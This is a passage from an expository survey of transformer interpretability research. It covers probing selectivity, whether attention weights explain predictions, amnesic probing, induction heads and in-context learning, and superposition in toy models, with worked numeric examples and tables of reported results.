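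The control task also complicated comparisons between layers. Linear probes scored 97.2 percent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 percent on its second, a difference that earlier studies had taken as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer is closer to the input, so probes may do better there only because the word is easier to identify. The same problem may affect some of the layer orderings for BERT, particularly for tasks in which the word alone largely determines the answer.

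Selectivity is based on the assumption that a probe's accuracy on random labels comes entirely from the probe. But the probe has to get the word's identity from the vector, and Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers suggests that some vectors make this easier than others. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74.5 percent on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested otherwise. It seems best to treat selectivity as a warning about large probes rather than a measurement of how much grammar a model contains.

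Researchers still use the method and have adapted it to test for other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

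### What single heads attend to

Attention weights can be studied without training an extra classifier. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues treated each of the 144 heads in the base model as a predictor. For a given word, the head's prediction was the other word that received the most attention. They compared these predictions with annotated newspaper sentences, using the best fixed rule, such as "always pick the next word", as a baseline.

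| Relation | Best single head (% correct) | Best fixed rule (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary and its verb | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Nobody had trained these heads to find objects or determiners. Another head linked expressions to an earlier mention of the same thing with 65 percent accuracy, close to the 69 percent of a simple rule-based program. But no head handled syntax as a whole, and for some relations the best head was barely better than always picking the word a fixed distance away. Clark and colleagues also trained a probe on the attention weights of all the heads, along with ordinary word vectors. The probe found the word that each word depends on 77 percent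 of the time, so BERT's knowledge of syntax seems to be spread over many heads.

Much of BERT's attention went to tokens with no obvious meaning. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of it went to the separator token, which marks the end of each stretch of text. The head that links objects to verbs mostly attended to the separator when the current word was not a noun. Clark and colleagues suspected that heads attend to the separator when their function doesn't apply, since a head's attention weights must sum to one and the weight has to go somewhere. In line with this, gradient estimates showed that changing the attention to the separator had very little effect on BERT's predictions from layer 5 onwards. Later work described by Rogers and her co-authors also took into account the length of the vectors that a head copies. The separator then mattered less, because a large weight on a very short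 vector adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

### Is attention an explanation?

By 2019, many papers were using attention weights to explain individual predictions, usually by highlighting the words with the largest weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if these highlights are faithful to the model, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

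Jain and Wallace mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and apply a single attention layer at the end. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. For newsgroup posts about sport, it was around 0.1. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, both figures rose to about 0.65. They explained that a recurrent network has already mixed the words together before it applies attention, so a weight on the vector for "waste" is not necessarily a weight on the word "waste".

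For the second requirement, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model attended mainly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the output at 0.01, still firmly negative. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by just 0.006. There were exceptions, such as when a network predicted from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Those predictions depended on a few telling words, and moving attention away from them changed the answer.

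Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but disputed the experiments with altered weights. A network computes its weights with parameters trained alongside everything else, and Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, separately for each text. This does not show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. Some of the tasks were also poor tests. On one set of news articles, a model forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. (These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.)

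Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) successfully trained complete models to imitate the original model's predictions while attending to different words. On film reviews, one such model scored 0.905, about the same as the original's 0.902. They then tested the attention weights in a much simpler network that looked at words one at a time. It scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter, even for a different network.

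The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. They argue that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but concede that their imitator models are a reason for caution for anyone seeking faithful ones. Serrano and Smith reached a similar view in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) by altering the attention weights of trained text classifiers. They found that attention is a noisy guide to importance, and that rankings based on gradients often predicted the effects of these changes better. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several attempts to make attention work as an explanation, and also cites researchers who asked why anyone should use it for that purpose when saliency methods already exist.

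None of the main experiments on either side used BERT. A transformer has many layers of attention with MLPs in between, so its attention weights probably correspond even less directly to individual words. Clark and colleagues replied that they had a different aim, which was to find out what the model had learned. For that, a head that tracks direct objects is interesting even if a given prediction does not depend on it.

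Average attention weights may reveal little about whether a model follows an instruction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes write a word after being told not to. When the forbidden word was otherwise very likely, its mention in the instruction received an average of 1.1 percent of attention in failures and 1.2 percent in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.6 percent in both.

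### Information present and information used

Probes have a similar problem because they can decode information that the model does not use. If a vector records a word's part of speech along some direction, but every later matrix in the model multiplies that direction by zero, a probe could read the part of speech perfectly even though that information has no effect on the output. This could happen in real models, since researchers have trained models on tasks that did not require a certain linguistic property and found that probes could decode it anyway.

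Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing the information. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from every vector, trained a new probe on what was left, and continued until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction w of length one, the deletion is

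h′ = h − (w · h) w

In the earlier three-number example, h = (2, 1, −1) and w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so their dot product is 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6, −1). The dot product of h′ and w is zero, and the part of h at right angles to w is unchanged. The researchers then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. Because deleting any direction may harm the predictions, they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

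The results below are for the last layer of the base model, whose vectors have 768 entries. The words were visible in the input, and BERT originally predicted about 94 percent of them correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards (%) | Word accuracy after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
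| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Part of speech clearly mattered. With that information deleted, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in some sentences where it had predicted "and", "of" and "a". Phrase boundaries were also easy to decode, but deleting them did no harm. Across the six properties in the experiment, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage the deletion did. The dependency result is hard to interpret, because the procedure deleted nearly the whole vector and random deletion was almost as destructive.

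Elazar and colleagues also repeated the deletion at earlier layers. Probes could read parts of speech at every layer with more than 80 percent accuracy. Deleting this information lowered word accuracy most at layer 11 of 12, by 41 points, although Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech near the start. When a marker hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, the deletion lowered accuracy most around layer 3 and at layer 12. Deleting phrase boundaries, which had made no difference at the last layer, had some effect in the middle layers. BERT may therefore use a property at one layer and merely retain it at another, and a probe's accuracy does not show which.

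The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and after some deletions later layers recovered the property. It also removes anything else that shares the deleted directions, so a drop in accuracy may be partly due to a correlated property. It is still a better test of whether the model uses a property than probing alone, because it intervenes on the model.

### What nobody has labelled

Amnesic probing still requires a probe trained on labels. Tenney and colleagues took their eight tasks from standard datasets, which were built around distinctions that linguists and engineers already considered important. The choice of linguistic theory also affects the result. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* reports that structural probes on BERT and ELMo did better in most languages with one scheme for drawing syntax trees than with another.

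A model may also divide language differently from human annotators. Clark and colleagues studied an attention head that linked possessors to the things they own, but it consistently picked out the "'s" where the annotators had marked the noun before it. They counted "'s" as correct and reported 80.5 percent accuracy. If they had scored the head strictly by the annotation, they would have missed this regular behavior.

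That mismatch was small enough for a person to spot. If BERT's vectors also encode a property that no linguist has named, there is no labeled dataset to train a probe for it. Each new probe can add one property to the list of known ones, but it doesn't show how much of the vector remains unexplained. SAEs, which researchers later compared directly with probes, don't need labels.

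## Induction heads and circuits in the residual stream

The "Circuits" project had worked without labels by reading the weights between neurons in image classifiers. Chris Olah, one of its members, later joined Anthropic, where he, Elhage and other colleagues tried to do the same for transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They began with models far smaller than any in practical use. These had at most two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and they usually had 12 attention heads per layer and no MLPs.

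"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" leaves out the MLPs, partly because the researchers had made much less progress on understanding them and partly because the mathematics is simpler without them. Setting aside layer normalisation, the only nonlinear step left is the softmax that produces the attention weights. Everything else multiplies vectors by matrices and adds the results, so one can multiply the matrices together to find what each path through the model does to a token.

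### The two halves of an attention head

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a head's matrices for the query, key, value and output (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O) only ever act in pairs. If x_j is the current token's vector and x_i is the vector of a token it might attend to, then

score(j, i) = x_jᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_i

output(j) = Σ_i A(j, i) (W_O W_V) x_i

where A(j, i) is the attention weight that softmax computes from the scores. The first pair of matrices, the QK circuit, determines where the head looks. The second pair, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. One can study the two independently. If a researcher records all the attention weights in one run and holds them fixed in a second, an attention-only model becomes a linear function of its input tokens.

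A model with no layers passes each token straight from the lookup table to the final matrix, so it can only learn which token usually comes next, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A one-layer model can also learn three-token patterns, which the paper calls skip-trigrams. In one, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" raise the score of "mind".

Because its QK and OV circuits are separate, an attention head that handles several phrases should sometimes mix them up. Suppose one head handles both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit links "in" and "at" to "keep", and its OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit involves all three tokens, so the head must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

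Most heads in the one-layer models copied, meaning they made a token they attended to more likely as the next token. To measure this, the researchers used the eigenvalues of the full OV matrix, which maps tokens to output scores. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied significantly. The researchers warned, however, that even when all of a matrix's eigenvalues are positive, some tokens can still lower their own scores.

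Even here, the model can be "read" only in a limited sense. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. The researchers compared their understanding to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, where the method is well understood but nobody could hold all the numbers in mind.

### Rotating the residual stream

The earlier claim that one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour takes only a few lines to check. Let R be a rotation, which is a matrix that changes directions but preserves lengths and angles, so that RᵀR is the identity. Replace every residual vector x with Rx. Then replace each matrix W_in that reads from the stream with W_in Rᵀ, and each matrix W_out that writes to it with R W_out. A component now reads

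(W_in Rᵀ)(Rx) = W_in x

which is exactly what it read before. What it writes comes out rotated in the same way as the rest of the sum. After the same adjustment to the lookup table and the final matrix, the model gives identical scores for every text.

In the earlier example, the stream holds (2, 1, −1) and the direction for "capital city" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). One possible rotation turns the vector into (2, −1, −1) and the direction into (1, 0, 0). Their dot product is 2 in both versions. In the first model, "capital city" is spread over two entries, and in the second it uses only the first entry, but the two models behave identically. Layer normalisation complicates the argument only slightly. One can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights, and the rest divides the vector by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change.

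Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the stream as having no privileged basis. Queries, keys and values also lack one. The hidden layer of an MLP has one because its nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees to lie along the first axis, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1) again. The order of rotation and ReLU matters, so one cannot freely rotate a layer of neurons.

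The argument shows only that nothing in the architecture favours the stream's entries over any other set of axes. The entries of a particular trained model may still be meaningful. But unlike image classifiers, the stream has no ready-made units for interpreters to inspect. They have to find its meaningful directions some other way, since the argument does not identify them.

### Completing a name

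Attention heads in different layers can combine because later heads read from the residual stream after earlier heads have written to it. An earlier head's output can affect a later head's queries, keys or values, which the paper calls Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to. In V-composition, the later head moves information that the earlier head has already moved, so the pair acts like a single extra head.

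In the two-layer model that the researchers examined most closely, K-composition mattered most, and it produced what they named induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* repeats the name "The Dursleys", which the tokeniser splits into "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", so an induction head has many chances to predict the next token from an earlier occurrence.

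Suppose the model has seen the name once, has now reached the second "urs", and must predict "leys". In the first layer, a previous-token head has attended from each token to the one before it and copied that token's identity into the current token's vector. Each vector from the first mention therefore carries the identity of both its own token and the one before it.

| Token in the first mention | Preceding token, added by the first-layer head | Does it match the current token, "urs"? |
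|---|---|---|
| D | The | No |
| urs | D | No |
| leys | urs | Yes |

In the second layer, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "urs", and its keys from the information in the middle column. The best match is therefore the first "leys", the token that came after "urs" last time. The OV circuit then reads that token's identity and raises the score of "leys" as the next token. When nothing matches, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does essentially nothing.

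A single ordinary layer cannot do this. Without an earlier head, the key for "leys" depends only on "leys", so it contains no information about "urs". One-layer models have a cruder method for split names. "Ralph" is a single token when it follows a space, but otherwise it splits into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" to an earlier single-token "Ralph" and predict "alph". The weights must store that particular connection, whereas an induction head works for any pair of tokens.

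Elhage and colleagues tested this by repeating a sequence of random tokens. The model could have learned nothing about the sequence in training, but the heads still attended to the right places. The weights were also consistent with the account, since the matching and copying circuits of all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, ran a more demanding check on similar models. He replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's predictions survived. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the first head's contribution. For the induction head, a simple rule of exact matching recovered about 65 percent. Matching on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75 percent, leaving roughly a quarter unexplained.

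Olah later reported that a software bug had hidden some of the composition in the main two-layer example, where two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. GPT-2 seems to contain a second induction mechanism. An earlier head attends to a previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends one position later. This mechanism uses Q-composition and requires position information in the residual stream, which the Anthropic models lacked.

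Induction heads also bear on the dispute about attention as an explanation. The attention map of the second-layer head correctly shows that it attends to "leys", but not why, and the first-layer head appears only to attend to the previous token. Gradients can understate the role of the preceding "urs", which made the match possible, because the softmax is almost flat when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token.

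### A sudden change early in training

Copying a name is a simple case of in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text without changing the weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They studied 34 models, from one-layer models without MLPs to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters.

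"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined induction heads by their behaviour because researchers could not interpret the weights of the large models. On a repeated random sequence, a head had to attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output had to raise that token's score. The paper measured in-context learning as the drop in loss from the 50th token of a text to the 500th. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token, measured in nats.

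In models with more than one layer, this score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. (A gain of 0.4 nats means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times the probability, on a geometric average.) For the large models, this window came 1 or 2 percent of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had neither induction heads nor the bump, and their in-context learning barely improved.

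The predictions for single tokens changed as expected. During the window, the model became much better at predicting "leys" in a repeated "The Dursleys". It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Shared timing is still weak evidence that one change caused the other. Olsson and colleagues noted that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one. The final score was also oddly constant, at about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models predicted better at every position, but gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

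### Interventions on small models

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could form an induction head. They mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

The model learns the number α for each head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The later token now carries some information about the token before it without needing an earlier head. One-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement that ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models with the change showed it sooner.

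They also removed heads from trained models one at a time, setting each head's output to zero and keeping the other heads' attention weights fixed. In small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most of the other heads individually raised the in-context learning score, apparently because a model that is worse at predicting by other means has more to gain from context.

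In models with MLPs, a head can also matter through its effect on neurons, so the result of removing it is harder to interpret. The researchers ran no ablations on the full-scale models because the compute required rises faster than model size. They took these limits into account when grading their evidence.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
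| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the copying test on random tokens and also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65 percent of its attention went to earlier lines with the same kind of pairing. Such heads seem to match tokens that are similar in some respect, whereas a simple induction head requires identical ones. These examples show that induction heads can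 do more than copy, but a few hand-picked cases are little evidence of how much of the model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

### Does copying explain learning from examples?

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean performing a new task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, which is narrower than a falling loss. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over correct examples of a task, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and scored the head by how much more likely the correct answer became.

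Induction heads and function-vector heads hardly overlapped. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 percent on both measures. The scores were correlated, though, so removing induction heads also removed some heads that partly encoded the task. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it seriously. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

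On the score that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, induction heads mattered more in most of the larger models. Much of the contradiction thus comes from using two definitions of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had acknowledged both and chosen the broader one, which favoured a mechanism for repeating text because so much text is repetitive.

Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no induction heads had earlier behaved like function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that induction might be a step toward the more abstract function-vector mechanism. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, examined this by training a one-billion-parameter model with little incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of tokens had already occurred in the text, they left the second token of the repeated pair out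 of the training loss, which excluded 31.7 percent of all tokens.

The resulting model was 66 percent less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80 percent on the matching test, against 12 in the ordinary model. Yet on 34 few-shot tasks, such as naming a country's capital, it averaged 19.5 percent, close to the ordinary model's 20.6. When the examples in the prompt never included the right answer, it outscored the ordinary model, 22.1 percent to 15.1. Part of the ordinary model's score had evidently come from copying answers out of the prompt. The resulting model also developed function-vector heads.

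This is good evidence that learning from examples does not require the sudden change. It does not show that induction is dispensable, because the training weakened copying without eliminating it. The accuracies are also low in absolute terms, and Şahin and colleagues based their main results on one training run per condition.

The original account of copying has held up better. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying component. At 1.7 billion parameters, they contained 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied random sequences more accurately. Induction heads therefore seem to form largely because models need to copy, and fewer form when another component does the copying. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that, in a simplified transformer, the training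 time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length.

Even copying may depend on more than attention. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head from small open models clearly reduced copying in some of them, but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage.

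### What the attention circuits left out

MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues estimated that their method could explain less than the remaining third, because many heads interact with MLPs. Their analysis of two-layer models relied on multiplying chains of matrices into a single matrix, which doesn't work when a neuron's nonlinear function is in the middle of the chain. To analyze MLPs, a researcher has to know what each neuron responds to and how later layers use its output, as in the work on image classifiers.

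The researchers had expected neurons to be readable, for much the same reason that neurons have a privileged basis, but they struggled to form any hypothesis about most of them. The exceptions were neurons about 5 percent of the way into the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In the question about Poland's capital, the framework could in principle trace how attention carries "Poland" to the end of the prompt, but not the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw", which takes place in an MLP.

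The other gap was the contents of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues deliberately avoided analysing the stream and instead studied the products of the weights that write to it and read from it. This is enough in a two-layer attention-only model, since every path begins and ends at tokens, which already have names. In a deep model, a head reads a vector that dozens of MLPs may have added to. For example, Olsson and colleagues supposed that the translation head matches abstract properties of words that earlier layers have computed, but they had no way to find the directions that represent those properties.

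In a February 2023 update, Olah called the lack of progress on MLPs the biggest weakness of the 2021 paper. He and his co-authors had suspected that the cause was superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions.

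## Why superposition led researchers away from neurons

Nobody can check directly whether a language model uses superposition, because there is no list of its features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen. The idea of superposition was older. Arora and colleagues had suggested that the vector for a word with several meanings might be a sum of vectors for the separate meanings, and *Zoom In* had used a similar idea to explain why a car detector fed into dog neurons.

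Superposition is geometrically plausible. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions could therefore hold far more features than dimensions, if the model can tolerate small overlaps between them.

### A network with known features

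The input to the toy network is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b) = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b)

Each column W_i of the matrix W is the direction for one feature, so h is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction. The bias b shifts each result up or down, and ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the loss

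L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, such a network never gains by representing more than m features. Its loss then behaves roughly like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_j · W_i)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In the linear network, overlap always increases the second sum by at least as much as the extra feature reduces the first. ReLU can remove some of the errors caused by overlap. If an active feature pushes the reading of an inactive one below zero, ReLU sets that reading back to zero. A negative bias can push small positive errors below zero, so that ReLU removes them too.

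### Five features in two dimensions

With five features, two dimensions and 90 percent sparsity, the trained network arranged the features as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If every direction has length one, the dot products are 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the others. A bias of −0.309 exactly cancels the overlap between neighbours. We can number the features 1 to 5 around the pentagon and give each active feature the value 1.

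| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is active, the network identifies it correctly but gives it a value of 1 − 0.309, which is too low. Trained networks compensate by making the directions slightly longer than one. When two neighbouring features are active together, their values come out exactly right because the overlap between them offsets the bias.

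When features 1 and 3 are active together, feature 1 gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into zero, and the same happens to feature 3. Feature 2 is inactive but gets 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309. The sum of directions 1 and 3 points exactly along direction 2, so no function of h alone could distinguish this pair from a weak feature 2.

The scheme therefore works only if such pairs are rare. If features are active independently of one another and each is active half the time, 81 percent of inputs contain two or more active features, and the readings are mostly useless. If each is active 10 percent of the time, 92 percent of inputs contain at most one active feature, and under 4 percent contain exactly two that are not neighbours. If each is active 1 percent of the time, only about one input in a thousand contains more than one.

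Real features are not independent, and a network can exploit that. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tended to put features that often occur together at right angles, or side by side when there was no room. Features that never occurred together tended to end up on opposite sides. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) showed that overlap between features that occur together can help the network recover them, as it does for neighbours in the pentagon. The networks in that study formed clusters of related features and circles, which researchers have seen in real language models but the original account did not explain.

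### How sparsity and importance decide

When the five features differ in importance, the result depends on how sparse they are. With no sparsity, the network gives the two most important features a dimension each and does not store the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it stores four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90 percent it stores all five. In larger toy networks, the less important features went into superposition first as sparsity increased, while the most important kept their own dimensions for longer.

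Elhage and colleagues found that these transitions are abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the network can drop either feature or store both as +1 and −1, which fails only when both are active. As the features' sparsity or relative importance changes, the best option switches suddenly. They took this as hopeful because it meant that superposition vanished completely under some conditions.

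They also trained a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length one. In the pentagon this comes to 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 2/5, so five features share two dimensions equally. The fractions in the trained networks clustered at a few values, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/3 for triangles, 3/4 for tetrahedra and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and her co-authors suspected that this pattern was partly peculiar to their toy network. They expected superposition itself to occur in real networks but were much less sure about the shapes.

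### Neurons that serve several features

The pentagon network has no neurons in the strict sense because one can rotate h freely, as with the residual stream. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a network and trained it to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the obvious solution uses two neurons per feature and would cover 20 features.

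Each neuron corresponded to a single feature when features were active often, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was active only one time in a thousand. The network was thus computing with features in superposition as well as storing them. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly would see one clear theme and miss the other features.

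If a language model's MLPs work this way, describing them neuron by neuron will fail, and rotating the axes won't help, because there are more features than axes. The residual stream, which has no privileged basis, should be at least as affected. Researchers would need a set of more directions than the space has dimensions, called an overcomplete basis or dictionary.

### Three strategies

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposes three ways to get such a list of features:

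- Train models that do not use superposition, so that features match neurons.
- Take an ordinary model and find an overcomplete dictionary for its activations afterwards.
- Combine the two, by training a model with less superposition and then finding a dictionary for what remains.

The first strategy was easy in the toy networks. Penalizing the size of the hidden activations removed superposition but raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected a large increase in loss for real models, because many features of language are extremely rare. For example, language models store information about people with only a modest public presence, including some of these researchers, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. Superposition lets a model represent such rare features without giving each its own neuron.

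Anthropic had already tried the first strategy a few months earlier. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in a transformer's MLPs with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the whole vector of neuron inputs and the multiplication is entry by entry. A strong signal on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays close to (4, 0, 0, 0). A signal spread over four neurons shrinks, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This should push the model to give each feature its own neuron.

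On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding a layer normalisation step after SoLU restored nearly all of the lost performance. The researchers judged neurons from both kinds of model without knowing which was which. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of neurons were interpretable in ordinary models and 60 percent in SoLU models. In 64-layer models with about 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33 and 42 percent.

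The neurons that were easier to interpret helped researchers explore the model. Some neurons in early layers responded to the word "die" only in German, Dutch or Afrikaans, and one in the middle layers responded to numbers only when they counted people. But normalisation scales small vectors back up, so it can restore the spread-out signals that SoLU had suppressed. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with those words. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU had probably made some features easier to see while hiding others. They later lost confidence in the measure as well, because a neuron's strong activations can share a theme even when its weak ones do not.

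### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) gave the argument that did most to end Anthropic's interest in the first strategy. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature cannot then be a combination of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

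They explained this with a single neuron that is either on or off. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the model is not storing extra features in overlapping directions.

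Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, because features can lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are at right angles, so a rotation separates them perfectly. Someone who knew only that each neuron responded to two features could not tell this layer from one with superposition.

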